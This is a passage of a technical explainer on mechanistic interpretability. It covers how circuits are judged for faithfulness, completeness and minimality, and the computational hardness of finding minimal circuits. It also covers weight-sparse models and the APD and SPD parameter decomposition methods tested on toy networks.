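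The circuit's logit difference is within 0.46 of the model's, which makes the circuit 87% faithful. Its completeness is more doubtful. The circuit and the model still had similar logit differences when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both. But when they searched for sets whose removal would make the two differ, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

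They also built a naive circuit without the backup heads, the heads that lower the right name's score, and a few others. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness and size would choose it over the full circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of them shows that it is less complete, although the search for bad cases found failures of similar size in both circuits.

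In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván showed that these formulas don't always match the words they are supposed to capture. A circuit can pass all three tests and still contain a smaller circuit that passes too. For example, in a network that adds contributions of 1, 1 and −1, the whole network passes because removing any contribution changes the total. But a single positive contribution also passes by itself, because it gives the same total of 1 as the network, and removing it leaves 0 in both. They also found incomplete circuits that become complete when researchers remove parts.

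### Statistical tests of published circuits

A threshold such as 1% is arbitrary, and removing even an irrelevant part may change the output slightly. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compared a circuit's connections with random ones. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new connections and recorded the change in performance. They repeated this to measure how much removing a presumably useless connection changes performance. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no larger effect.

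They ran two further tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a random example. The independence test checks whether the network's performance without the circuit is statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. The table shows the results for six circuits, including two written into a transformer by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
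|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a function's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections in two of the circuits from trained models with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. But all the circuits from trained models did far better than random subnetworks, so the failures suggest that the original researchers had found something real but misjudged which parts belonged in each circuit.

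The minimality test removes one connection at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, much like the simpler rule that Wang and colleagues avoided. If two connections can stand in for each other, both may therefore look unnecessary. The indirect-object circuit could have failed partly because of its backup heads. Passing the test means only that there was no clear evidence of an unnecessary connection, and the correction for testing many connections at once makes such evidence harder to find.

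### "Nothing removable" and "smallest possible"

Greedy pruning goes through the parts in some order and removes each one that the circuit can do without. It stops when it can't remove any single remaining part, but the resulting circuit isn't guaranteed to be small.

If a network adds four parts, P = a, Q = b, R = a − b and S = −a, the total is always a. Under zero ablation, a removed part contributes 0, and a circuit is faithful if its parts still add up to a for all values of a and b.

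| Parts kept | Total | Total for a = 2, b = 5 | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | a | 2 | Yes |
| Q, R, S | 0 | 0 | No |
| P, R, S | a − b | −3 | No |
| P, Q, S | b | 5 | No |
| P, Q, R | 2a | 4 | No |
| Q, R | a | 2 | Yes |
| P | a | 2 | Yes |

Greedy pruning can't remove anything from the four-part circuit, because removing any single part breaks it. Yet three of the four parts can be removed together. The pair Q and R is better, since no part or group of parts can be removed from it without breaking it, but it is still twice the size of P.

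*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) names these differences. The four-part circuit is locally minimal, meaning that no single part can be removed without making it unfaithful. Q and R are subset-minimal, meaning that no group of parts can be removed either. P is cardinally minimal, because no faithful circuit has fewer parts. A weaker grade, quasi-minimal, requires only that at least one part can't be removed.

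Greedy pruning gets stuck here because adding a part can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. P works alone, but not together with Q. Something similar can happen in GPT-2 small, where some heads make the right answer less likely and a circuit without them scores higher. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. They prove that with a monotonic test, one greedy sweep through the parts always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

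It may still not be the smallest. Suppose a network answers "yes" if part 1 fires, or if parts 2 and 3 both fire. All three fire exactly when the right answer is "yes", removed parts never fire, and part 4 does nothing. Pruning in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 removes part 1, because 2 and 3 are enough, and ends with parts 2 and 3. Pruning in the reverse order ends with part 1 alone. The size of the "minimal" circuit depends on where the researcher started. (Neither circuit is complete, since the network uses both routes.)

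Whether a test is monotonic depends on the ablation. Hadad and colleagues consider a demanding test, in which the circuit must stay faithful under every combination of values that the removed parts could each take on a range of inputs. Restoring a part gives it its actual value, which the test already allowed, so adding parts can't make a faithful circuit fail. P alone fails this test, because Q, R and S need not cancel when their values vary independently. Only the full set of four passes. Q, R and S are therefore superfluous only if the explanation may assume that they cancel.

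### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and so about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads, far too many to test one by one. A search might not need to test them all, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved limits on what any method can guarantee in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts.

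Finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard, even for a single input. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the network's size. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Many related problems are also hard to approximate, so a fast method can't guarantee that its circuit is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest possible size.

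These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works on every possible network, but trained networks may be easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is the right place to start when so little is known about the problem, and suggest that experimental failures are consistent with the results.

Their fallback is the quasi-minimal circuit, which is quick to find. Suppose the parts are removed one after another in a fixed order. The circuit is faithful at the start and unfaithful at the end, so at some point removing a part breaks it. A binary search finds such a point by repeatedly halving the interval. With a million parts, this takes about 20 checks, compared with a million for one greedy pass and up to roughly a trillion for passes repeated until no single part can be removed. However, only one part of the resulting circuit is known to be necessary.

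Hadad and colleagues find the smallest circuit using blocking sets, groups of parts that a circuit can't lose all at once. With a monotonic test, every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest circuit. In the yes-or-no network, the smallest blocking sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Part 1 belongs to both, so the smallest circuit is part 1 alone.

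Choosing the smallest such collection is NP-complete, but good solvers can often do it quickly. Listing the blocking sets is the other bottleneck. Hadad and colleagues listed only those with up to three parts, which gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. On small image classifiers, some greedily pruned circuits matched this bound, which proves they were as small as possible.

#### Circuits that hold for a whole range of inputs

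Ordinary pruning checks faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output for every input in a range. They used it to prove that a network and its circuit, given the same input, never differed in output by more than a set tolerance. The range consisted of small changes to a batch of images. The circuits' parts were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. They found 100 circuits per dataset with each method, using zero ablation.

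| Dataset | Average size, sampled inputs | Average size, with proof | Sampled circuits that held on the whole range | Average time, sampled | Average time, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the circuits found with the verifier held on the whole range, and they were between 2% and 26% larger. Ordinary pruning had apparently removed parts that the networks needed on images barely different from the sample. A part that is superfluous on a few inputs may be needed on similar ones, and here keeping a few extra neurons or filters was enough to fix the problem.

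The proofs took thousands of times as long as sampling, even for these small networks, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest models. For language models, claims that a circuit is minimal still rely on sampled inputs and approximate searches.

### Scoring circuits at many sizes

Every circuit depends on a choice about how much to prune. A stricter threshold gives a smaller and usually less faithful circuit, so comparing two methods at one threshold can be unfair to either. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections.

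At each size, it measures faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the network scores 1. It can also score above 1, if pruning removed parts that hurt performance.

Mueller and colleagues plot f against circuit size and compute two areas. The area under the curve is larger for methods that better find the parts that help with the task. The area between the curve and the line f = 1, called the circuit-model distance, is smaller for methods that better reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, and 0 is the best score. To put different kinds of circuit on one scale, they count a whole node, such as an attention head, as all of its outgoing connections.

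The table gives the circuit-model distance for several methods on the indirect-object task. The final evaluation replaced the parts missing from each circuit with values from altered prompts, whatever ablation the search had used.

| Method of scoring parts | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ablating each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, resampling | 0.03 | 0.15 |
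| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients, resampling | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Learned gates on connections | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching on whole nodes, resampling | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Measuring each connection's effect exactly worked best on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen, where a gradient estimate did much better. One reason may be that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow. Another may be that the effect of removing one connection can be a poor predictor of the effect of removing thousands together. Whole-node circuits did badly because including a node adds every connection that leaves it to the circuit's size. Resampling had an advantage over mean ablation because the final evaluation also used resampling.

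The benchmark is less sensitive to small circuits than it looks, because it weights each range of circuit sizes by the share of connections it spans. The range from 50% to 100% makes up half of the total, and everything below 1% makes up a hundredth. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at up to 2% of the connections and everything from 5% would still have a distance of 0.03. The curve is more informative than the area for someone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

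### Training networks to have small circuits

Pruning can only remove what a network doesn't need, so if training has spread a simple behaviour over thousands of weights, even the smallest faithful circuit will be unreadable. Gao and colleagues therefore changed the training, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has few connections, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many neurons.

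They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they trained gates that switched individual neurons and channels on or off, replacing the activation of any that were off with its average (mean ablation), to find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. The sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

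The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the type from the second. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. When Gao and colleagues ablated the circuits and kept everything else, performance on the tasks collapsed.

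In another task, the model chooses between one and two closing brackets. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding text, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This mechanism suggested that a long list would dilute the average and make the model fail to detect that the list was nested. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The explanation predicted behaviour outside the examples used for pruning, which a circuit that merely fitted those examples might not do.

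Even here, pruning often left nodes with almost no effect, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand. In the bracket circuit, they also found an attention layer that mostly amplified a signal from the layer before it. They deleted the later layer's contribution and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. This shortens the description but treats two parts of the network as one, and they warn that using such rescaling freely can hide computations that share the same parts. To check this case, they replaced the later signal with a multiple of the earlier one across general code. The model's loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the signal, so most of it was redundant.

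Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. If a model's total size is fixed, making its weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect the method to produce interpretable models as capable as the most advanced ones.

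To study existing dense models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. This is early evidence that the two models represent quote type in related ways, but it is far from a full circuit for the dense model.

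Small circuits don't guarantee that each connection has a clear meaning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested this weight by weight and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each.

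## Splitting the weights so that few parts are needed on each input

A circuit either includes a weight or leaves it out. If a weight contributes to several mechanisms, a researcher may prefer to divide it among them, so that a weight of 3 counts as 2 for one mechanism and 1 for another. Parameter decomposition divides all of a network's weights in this way.

A network's weights, written out as one long list, form a vector θ. Parameter decomposition writes this vector as a sum,

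θ = P₁ + P₂ + ... + P_C,

where each parameter component P_c is a list of the same length as θ, and therefore a full set of weights in its own right. To run the network with only some of its mechanisms, a researcher adds up the corresponding components and uses the result as the weights. A component can combine pieces of many neurons, attention heads and layers. Braun and colleagues chose to look for mechanisms among the weights partly for this reason, and partly because training creates mechanisms by changing the weights.

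### Three conditions

A vector can be written as a sum of components in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues set three conditions. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each component should be simple.

They measure a component's complexity by the total rank of its weight matrices across all layers. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ. Its output lies along u, with a size proportional to how far the input lies along v. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices and cannot be a sum of fewer.

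Each condition is easy to meet alone. For example, components made entirely of zeros are as simple as possible. A set of components can even meet two of the conditions and still explain nothing.

| Conditions | A useless solution | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up to the weights; few components per input | The whole network as one component | Simplicity |
| Adds up to the weights; simple components | One component for each individual weight | Few components per input |
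| Few components per input; simple components | One rank-one component for each training input | Adding up to the weights |

The last row works because, on any single input x, a rank-one matrix can give the same output as any matrix W. The matrix (Wx)xᵀ/|x|² turns x into Wx. A collection of such matrices, one per input, is a lookup table. In general, these matrices don't add up to W.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

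Braun and colleagues published Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. It starts with random components and improves them by gradient descent, one batch of inputs at a time:

1. Run the network and estimate how much each component contributes to the output on each input.
2. Select the components with the highest estimates.
3. Run the network again with only the selected components.
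4. Adjust the components to bring the second output closer to the first, to bring their sum closer to the original weights, and to reduce their rank.

The estimates in step 1 come from gradients, because measuring the effects directly would take a run for every combination of components. A component's attribution is roughly its inner product with the gradient of the output:

A_c(x) ≈ P_c · ∂f/∂θ

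For the network y = 3a + 0·b, the gradient with respect to the two weights is (a, b). On the input (2, 5), the component (3, 0) has an attribution of 6, which is exactly how much y would fall if the component were removed. In a network with nonlinear steps, the attribution only approximates this drop, as in attribution patching.

Step 2 uses a rule called batch top-k. If k is 2 and a batch has 1,000 inputs, APD keeps the 2,000 highest attributions in the batch. It might keep four components for one input and none for another, but the average per input is always k.

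In step 3, the selected components have to produce the output without the rest, so training makes them contribute more to the output on that input. Braun and colleagues sometimes also compared hidden activations between the two runs, because the components might otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

Gradient descent cannot reduce rank directly, because rank jumps from one whole number to the next. APD uses a matrix's singular values instead, which are the strengths of the perpendicular rank-one pieces that make it up. The penalty raises each singular value λ to a power p between 0 and 1, and adds up the results for the selected components:

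Σ λᵖ

With p = ½, two singular values of 1 give a penalty of 2, while a single value of 2 gives 1.41, so the penalty favours fewer pieces. But making any piece weaker also lowers the penalty.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

APD is impractical for large networks because each component uses as much memory as the whole network and researchers have to choose k. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, one of the method's developers, told Filan that the team had searched for values of k that gave the mechanisms they already knew were there, which is not possible with a language model.

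Gradients can also badly underestimate a component's importance. An attention head may attend so strongly to one position that slightly changing its weights barely affects the output. The gradient is then close to zero, even though removing the weights would change the output a great deal.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from June 2025, introduces a method of the same name (SPD) that splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

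W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + u_Cv_Cᵀ

For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a subcomponent takes 2,000 numbers, whereas an APD component takes a million. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this kind of split to singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. It never gives more pieces than the matrix's rank, and it doesn't take into account what later layers do with the result. SPD can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and it chooses them by their effect on the output.

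If a mechanism has a higher rank or spans several layers, researchers have to assemble it from subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs. They could easily recognise these groups in toy networks, but they would need an algorithm to find them in larger networks.

#### Importance and random masks

SPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). It then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

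m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each subcomponent. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. An importance of 0.95 means that removing up to 5% of the subcomponent should be harmless. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances so that the masked network gives the original output whatever the random numbers are.

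The mask is a random value between g and 1 because using g itself would let the mask do part of the computation. For y = 3a, a subcomponent with a weight of 10 and a mask of 0.3 would give the right answer. With random masks between 0.3 and 1, its output would vary between 3a and 10a, so training would rule out this solution.

Random masks also expose parts that cancel. For example, three parts with weights 3, 5 and −5 add up to 3, and removing the last two together leaves the total unchanged. But masks of 0.9 and 0.1 on those two change the total to 3 + 4.5 − 0.5 = 7, so neither can have an importance of 0 unless training shrinks both to zero.

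Measuring importance exactly would require testing every combination of masks, so SPD learns to predict it. Each subcomponent has its own very small neural network, the causal importance function. This function receives one number, the component of the layer's input along v, and outputs g. It could satisfy the output test by always giving 1, so SPD adds a penalty on importance:

L_importance = Σ_l Σ_c |g_c^l(x)|ᵖ

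Here l runs over the network's weight matrices, c runs over the subcomponents of each matrix, and p is any positive number. Splitting a necessary subcomponent in half doesn't reduce the penalty, because the network needs both halves and each has an importance of 1. In a sparse autoencoder with a squared penalty, by contrast, splitting a latent of strength 1 into two identical latents of strength ½ would halve the penalty.

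The full objective adds this penalty to the error in the weights and two measures of output error. The first measure is computed with every matrix masked at once, and the second, which is less noisy, with one matrix masked at a time.

| Fault in APD | Source of the fault | What SPD does instead |
|---|---|---|
| High memory cost | Every component is as large as the network | Uses rank-one pieces of single matrices |
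| Sensitivity to settings | Researchers choose k, and only selected components learn from an input | Learns the importances, and lets almost every subcomponent learn from every input |
| Wrong attributions | Gradients describe only small changes | Trains on actual removals, whole or partial |
| Components that are too weak | The rank penalty shrinks singular values | Has no rank penalty, since each piece has rank one |

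Researchers still have to choose the weight of the importance penalty. If it is too low, several subcomponents do what one could do alone. If it is too high, importances drop well below 1 and the masked network reproduces the output poorly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that results are much less sensitive to this weight than to k.

The importance function is also too simple for some networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A function that receives information about only one token must score both occurrences of "bank" the same, although the second probably matters more for "manager". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) keeps the rank-one components but lets a component's importance at each token depend on the whole sequence.

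### Tests on toy networks

Researchers tested both methods on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. The simplest comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). It compresses five numbers into two and then tries to recover the original five:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Most of the inputs are zero at any one time. W has five columns, one for each input, and each column is a direction in two-dimensional space. After training, the columns often point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

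Suppose the columns have length 1, and only the first input is active, with a value of 1. Multiplying by W gives the first column. Multiplying the result by Wᵀ gives the dot product of this column with each of the five columns, which is 1 for itself, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Adding a bias b of −0.31 and applying the ReLU turns the values for the other four columns into zeros.

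Removing the other four columns of W from both steps leaves the output unchanged. In the first step, those columns would have been multiplied by zero. In the second, they would have produced four values that the ReLU sets to zero anyway. This suggests splitting W into five rank-one components, one per column, so that the network needs only the components for the active inputs. Singular value decomposition could not find these five components, because W has rank two and the method would return only two.

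The table shows how closely each method's components matched the columns of W, in this network and in a larger one that compresses 40 inputs into 10 numbers. The direction score is the cosine similarity between the component and the column, and the length score is the component's length divided by the column's. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

| Network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
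|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the right directions, but APD's components were about 11% and 7% too short. APD was also hard to tune. It succeeded on the smaller network only after a change to how it calculated attributions, and that change didn't help elsewhere. SPD gave the same result with different random seeds. On the smaller network, it started with 20 subcomponents and 15 shrank to almost nothing, so the researchers didn't need to specify the right number in advance.

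#### A step that every input needs

Filan objected that tests like this mainly check whether a method finds one part for each input feature, and show little about whether it can find steps in a computation. Sharkey shared the concern and suggested inserting another matrix between W and Wᵀ, either the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, or a rotation. Every input needs this whole matrix, so the method should keep it as a single component. Sharkey thought the team had tried this with APD but couldn't remember whether it had worked.

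*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports results for the identity version. APD failed to find the right mechanisms. SPD found the five columns of W, plus two rank-one subcomponents that added up to the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which is the fewest possible for a rank-two matrix. In the larger network, it found 40 columns and 10 subcomponents for the identity. The tests didn't include a rotation, but SPD should handle one similarly, because a rotation has the same rank as the identity and the network uses all of it on every input.

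The pentagon shows why SPD doesn't split the identity into five pieces, one per feature. If w is a column of length 1, the matrix wwᵀ passes that column through unchanged. But these five matrices add up to 2.5 times the identity. Multiplying each by 0.4 corrects the sum, but each piece then passes on only 40% of its own feature. The other four have to supply the rest, so every input would need all five pieces, when two are enough.

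A transcoder doesn't have to match the original weights, so it could learn five or fifty latents for this step. For linear steps, requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights prevents the feature splitting that affects sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Only the sum of the two pieces that SPD finds is a mechanism, though. The pieces have no individual meaning, because many other pairs add up to the identity equally well.

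#### One hundred functions from fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues also built a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and has to output x + ReLU(x) for each. A fixed random matrix first spreads the inputs over 1,000 dimensions. A layer of 50 neurons reads from this space and writes its results back. A residual connection carries the original inputs straight to the output, so the neurons only have to supply ReLU(x). The trained network had a lower error than it would have had by computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest.

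APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues tested this by repeatedly removing half of the components. The error rose only slightly when they kept the components for the active inputs, and much more when they removed them. However, some components also helped compute a second function.

Like APD, SPD split the weights that lead into the neurons by function, giving 100 subcomponents. APD had divided the weights that lead out into about 100 parts, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that the network seemed to need together on every input, so they formed one mechanism of rank 50. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's result to a poor choice of k, but acknowledges that the researchers had not known which answer to expect for the outgoing weights, half of those in the test. The main evidence for SPD's version is that its parts match the original network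 more closely and don't mix functions.

SPD also worked on versions with the neurons spread over two or three layers, although the results depended on the random seed. APD had worked on two layers, with more errors than on one, but did poorly on three.

Later work casts doubt on what the network computes. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its low error to the residual connection. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so the connection returns each input mixed with small amounts of the others. The neurons have to correct for this, which makes their real target

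y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix of small numbers determined by the random directions. A network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average error of 0.0833 when M is zero. Bhagat and colleagues found that, on sparse inputs, a network trained without M did no better than this. Increasing M improved the result up to a point. When they took a network trained with M and continued its training without it, the advantage disappeared immediately.

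The network's advantage therefore probably comes from the mixing, rather than from computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD and SPD did split neurons that several inputs share, but the test gives little evidence that they can separate functions computed in superposition, where such a method would be most useful.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, produced a network that does appear to compute all 100 functions. They removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Doubling an error then multiplies the loss by 16 instead of 4, so ignoring half of the functions leads to a very high loss. The network computes all 100 about equally well. Each function uses five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. When they moved the activations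 from one function's neurons to another's, the output always switched to the second function. They plan to use this network to test both decomposition methods.

The original APD and SPD experiments all used toy networks. Goodfire, the company where Sharkey works, has since decomposed a 67-million-weight language model with a successor to SPD that uses adversarial masks.

### Counting per input or in total

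Suppose one input needs components 1, 3 and 5, and another needs 2, 4 and 6. Each input needs only three components, but a reader has to understand all six to follow both. Filan asked Sharkey why APD minimises the number of components used per input and not the total.

Sharkey replied that the total should be small too, and that training on many inputs favours components that the inputs can share. Filan couldn't see how, because step 4 would strengthen components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on the other. They agreed on a different explanation, which is that if the network uses the same parts on both inputs, training will push both sets of components towards those parts, and the sets will merge.

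Duplicating a mechanism never reduces the number of components needed on an input, because the components must add up to the network's weights. Suppose the network computes y = 3a. If two copies of the mechanism each handled half of the inputs, both would need a weight of 3, and they would add up to 6. Two components with weights of 1.5 would have the right sum, but every input would need both.

Minimising only the total would also rule out useful divisions. Suppose a matrix of rank 100 handles 100 separate inputs, only one of which is active at a time. Dividing it into 100 components, one per input, leaves the total rank unchanged, but each input then needs only one rank-one component, which makes the matrix much easier to understand.

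Filan raised a similar case, in which each layer of a three-layer network is one component. Sharkey said this would be the best decomposition only if every neuron were active on every input. The ReLUs would then do nothing, and one linear map could replace the whole network. If half the inputs used one half of each layer and the rest used the other half, six half-layer components would be better, because each input would need only three of them.

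Counting the parts needed on each input is therefore a reasonable way to decide how to divide a network, but the count does not measure how much work the finished explanation requires.

### Is there a true decomposition?

The argument that duplicate components will merge assumes that the network has real parts for them to match. Filan asked whether APD depends on such a true decomposition or just searches for the most convenient one, and Sharkey was undecided. The designer of a toy network has a particular explanation in mind, and would reject an equivalent one that used more components or more complicated ones. But the designer might reject it only because the first explanation is shorter, in which case "true" would mean little more than "shortest and simplest", even for a designed network.

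The toy tests can't settle this question. Braun and colleagues treat the columns of W as the true mechanisms because the columns add up to W, few of them matter on each input, and each has rank one. APD optimises for these same three conditions, so recovering the columns shows that the optimisation works, but not that the conditions are the right ones.

If the best decomposition is just the one that scores best, the choice depends on scoring rules that are partly arbitrary. Rank, for example, depends on how a network is divided into layers. Braun and colleagues point out that two networks could carry out essentially the same computation, one in a single layer and the other across several, and the second could count as more complex. They would prefer a measure that ignores such differences but don't have one. SPD has a related bias, because each of its subcomponents belongs to a single matrix.

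### Networks that use every part on every input

Both methods depend on there being inputs on which the network doesn't need a given mechanism. A network trained on modular addition may not have any. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, 100 + 20 = 7. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) worked out how a small transformer does this. For inputs a and b, the network gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

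cos(ω(a + b − c)),

and chooses the answer with the highest score. The frequencies ω are whole multiples of 2π/113, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. At a wrong answer, some of the cosines are lower. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the set of frequencies as fixed, which means that the network uses the same ones for every pair of inputs.

When Filan asked about networks like this, Sharkey said that all their mechanisms might be active all the time, in which case APD would return the original network as one component. If five mechanisms are necessary on every input, merging them reduces the number of components from five to one without changing the total rank, so APD favors merging them. Sharkey called this "a bullet I'm willing to bite". He thinks that some networks can't be divided, and that a network trained only on modular addition is very different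 from a language model.

However, researchers have divided the modular addition network further. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* treats the frequencies as separate parts of the algorithm, and measures how the network performs without the frequencies it relies on, or without all the others. This division makes the network much easier to understand, but counting components per input doesn't capture that benefit. SPD would probably not recover the division. It would return rank-one pieces with importances close to 1, and, as with the identity matrix, its objective would barely favor pieces that each match one frequency over pieces that mix several.

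The problem would be smaller in a network that also performed other tasks. Most inputs would then not require modular addition, so either method could separate it from the rest of the network's computation. But modular addition might still appear as one large component spanning several dimensions and layers, and Sharkey acknowledged that APD would not immediately show how the parts of such a component work together.

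## Testing whether the parts left out are really unused

If a component has a causal importance of 0 on an input, removing it should not change the output. The result can depend on what else the researcher removes, and on whether they remove all or only part of the component.

### Three tests

Suppose a researcher has marked some of a network's parts as unused on a particular input. There are three ways to check this:

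- One at a time: remove a single marked part, keep everything else, and repeat for each part.
- All at once: remove every marked part together and run what remains.
- Any combination: remove any selection of the marked parts, wholly or partly. The output has to stay the same every time.

Circuit researchers usually use the all-at-once test, in which they run a circuit with everything outside it ablated. For weights, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduced the any-combination test, which requires the output to stay the same for every permitted set of masks, not just on average over random ones.

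The other two tests are special cases of this one, so parts that fail either of them also fail the any-combination test.

If the weight in y = 3a is split into components 3, 5 and −5, removing both 5 and −5 leaves the output unchanged because they cancel, but removing only −5 changes it to 8a. The pair passes the test of removing both components at once but fails the test of removing any combination of them, so Bushnaq and colleagues would count both as causally important.

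| Parts marked as unused | One at a time | All at once | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight of zero | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Weights of 5 and −5, next to a weight of 3 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Two paths, either of which is enough for a "yes" | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Four parts that add 1, 1, −1 and −1 to a score, when the answer changes only if the score moves by more than 1.5 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

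In the last row, removing one part moves the score by 1, and removing all four doesn't move it. Removing just the two negative parts raises it by 2, which changes the answer.

The any-combination test can also be too strict. If 5 and −5 were a single component, its weight would be 0 and removing it would be harmless, so the result depends on what counts as one part. Partial removal can cause a similar problem, as zero ablation does when the next layer squares a value of −1 or 1. If a part changes such a value from −1 to 1, removing half of the part leaves 0, which squares to 0 instead of 1. The test then counts the part as used, even though the next layer gives the same output for −1 and 1.

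### A decomposition that explains nothing

An entire decomposition can pass the all-at-once test without explaining anything. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a lookup table with one simple component per training input. Each component has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on all others. These components generally don't add up to the network's weights, but an extra component that has an importance of 0 on every input can make up the difference.

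For the network y = 3a and 1,000 training inputs, this gives 1,000 components with a weight of 3 and an extra one with a weight of −2,997, which add up to the network's weight of 3. Each input needs only one component to produce exactly the right output. But someone could build all the components except the extra one from a list of the network's inputs and outputs, without looking at its weights, so those components can't explain how the network computes its outputs.

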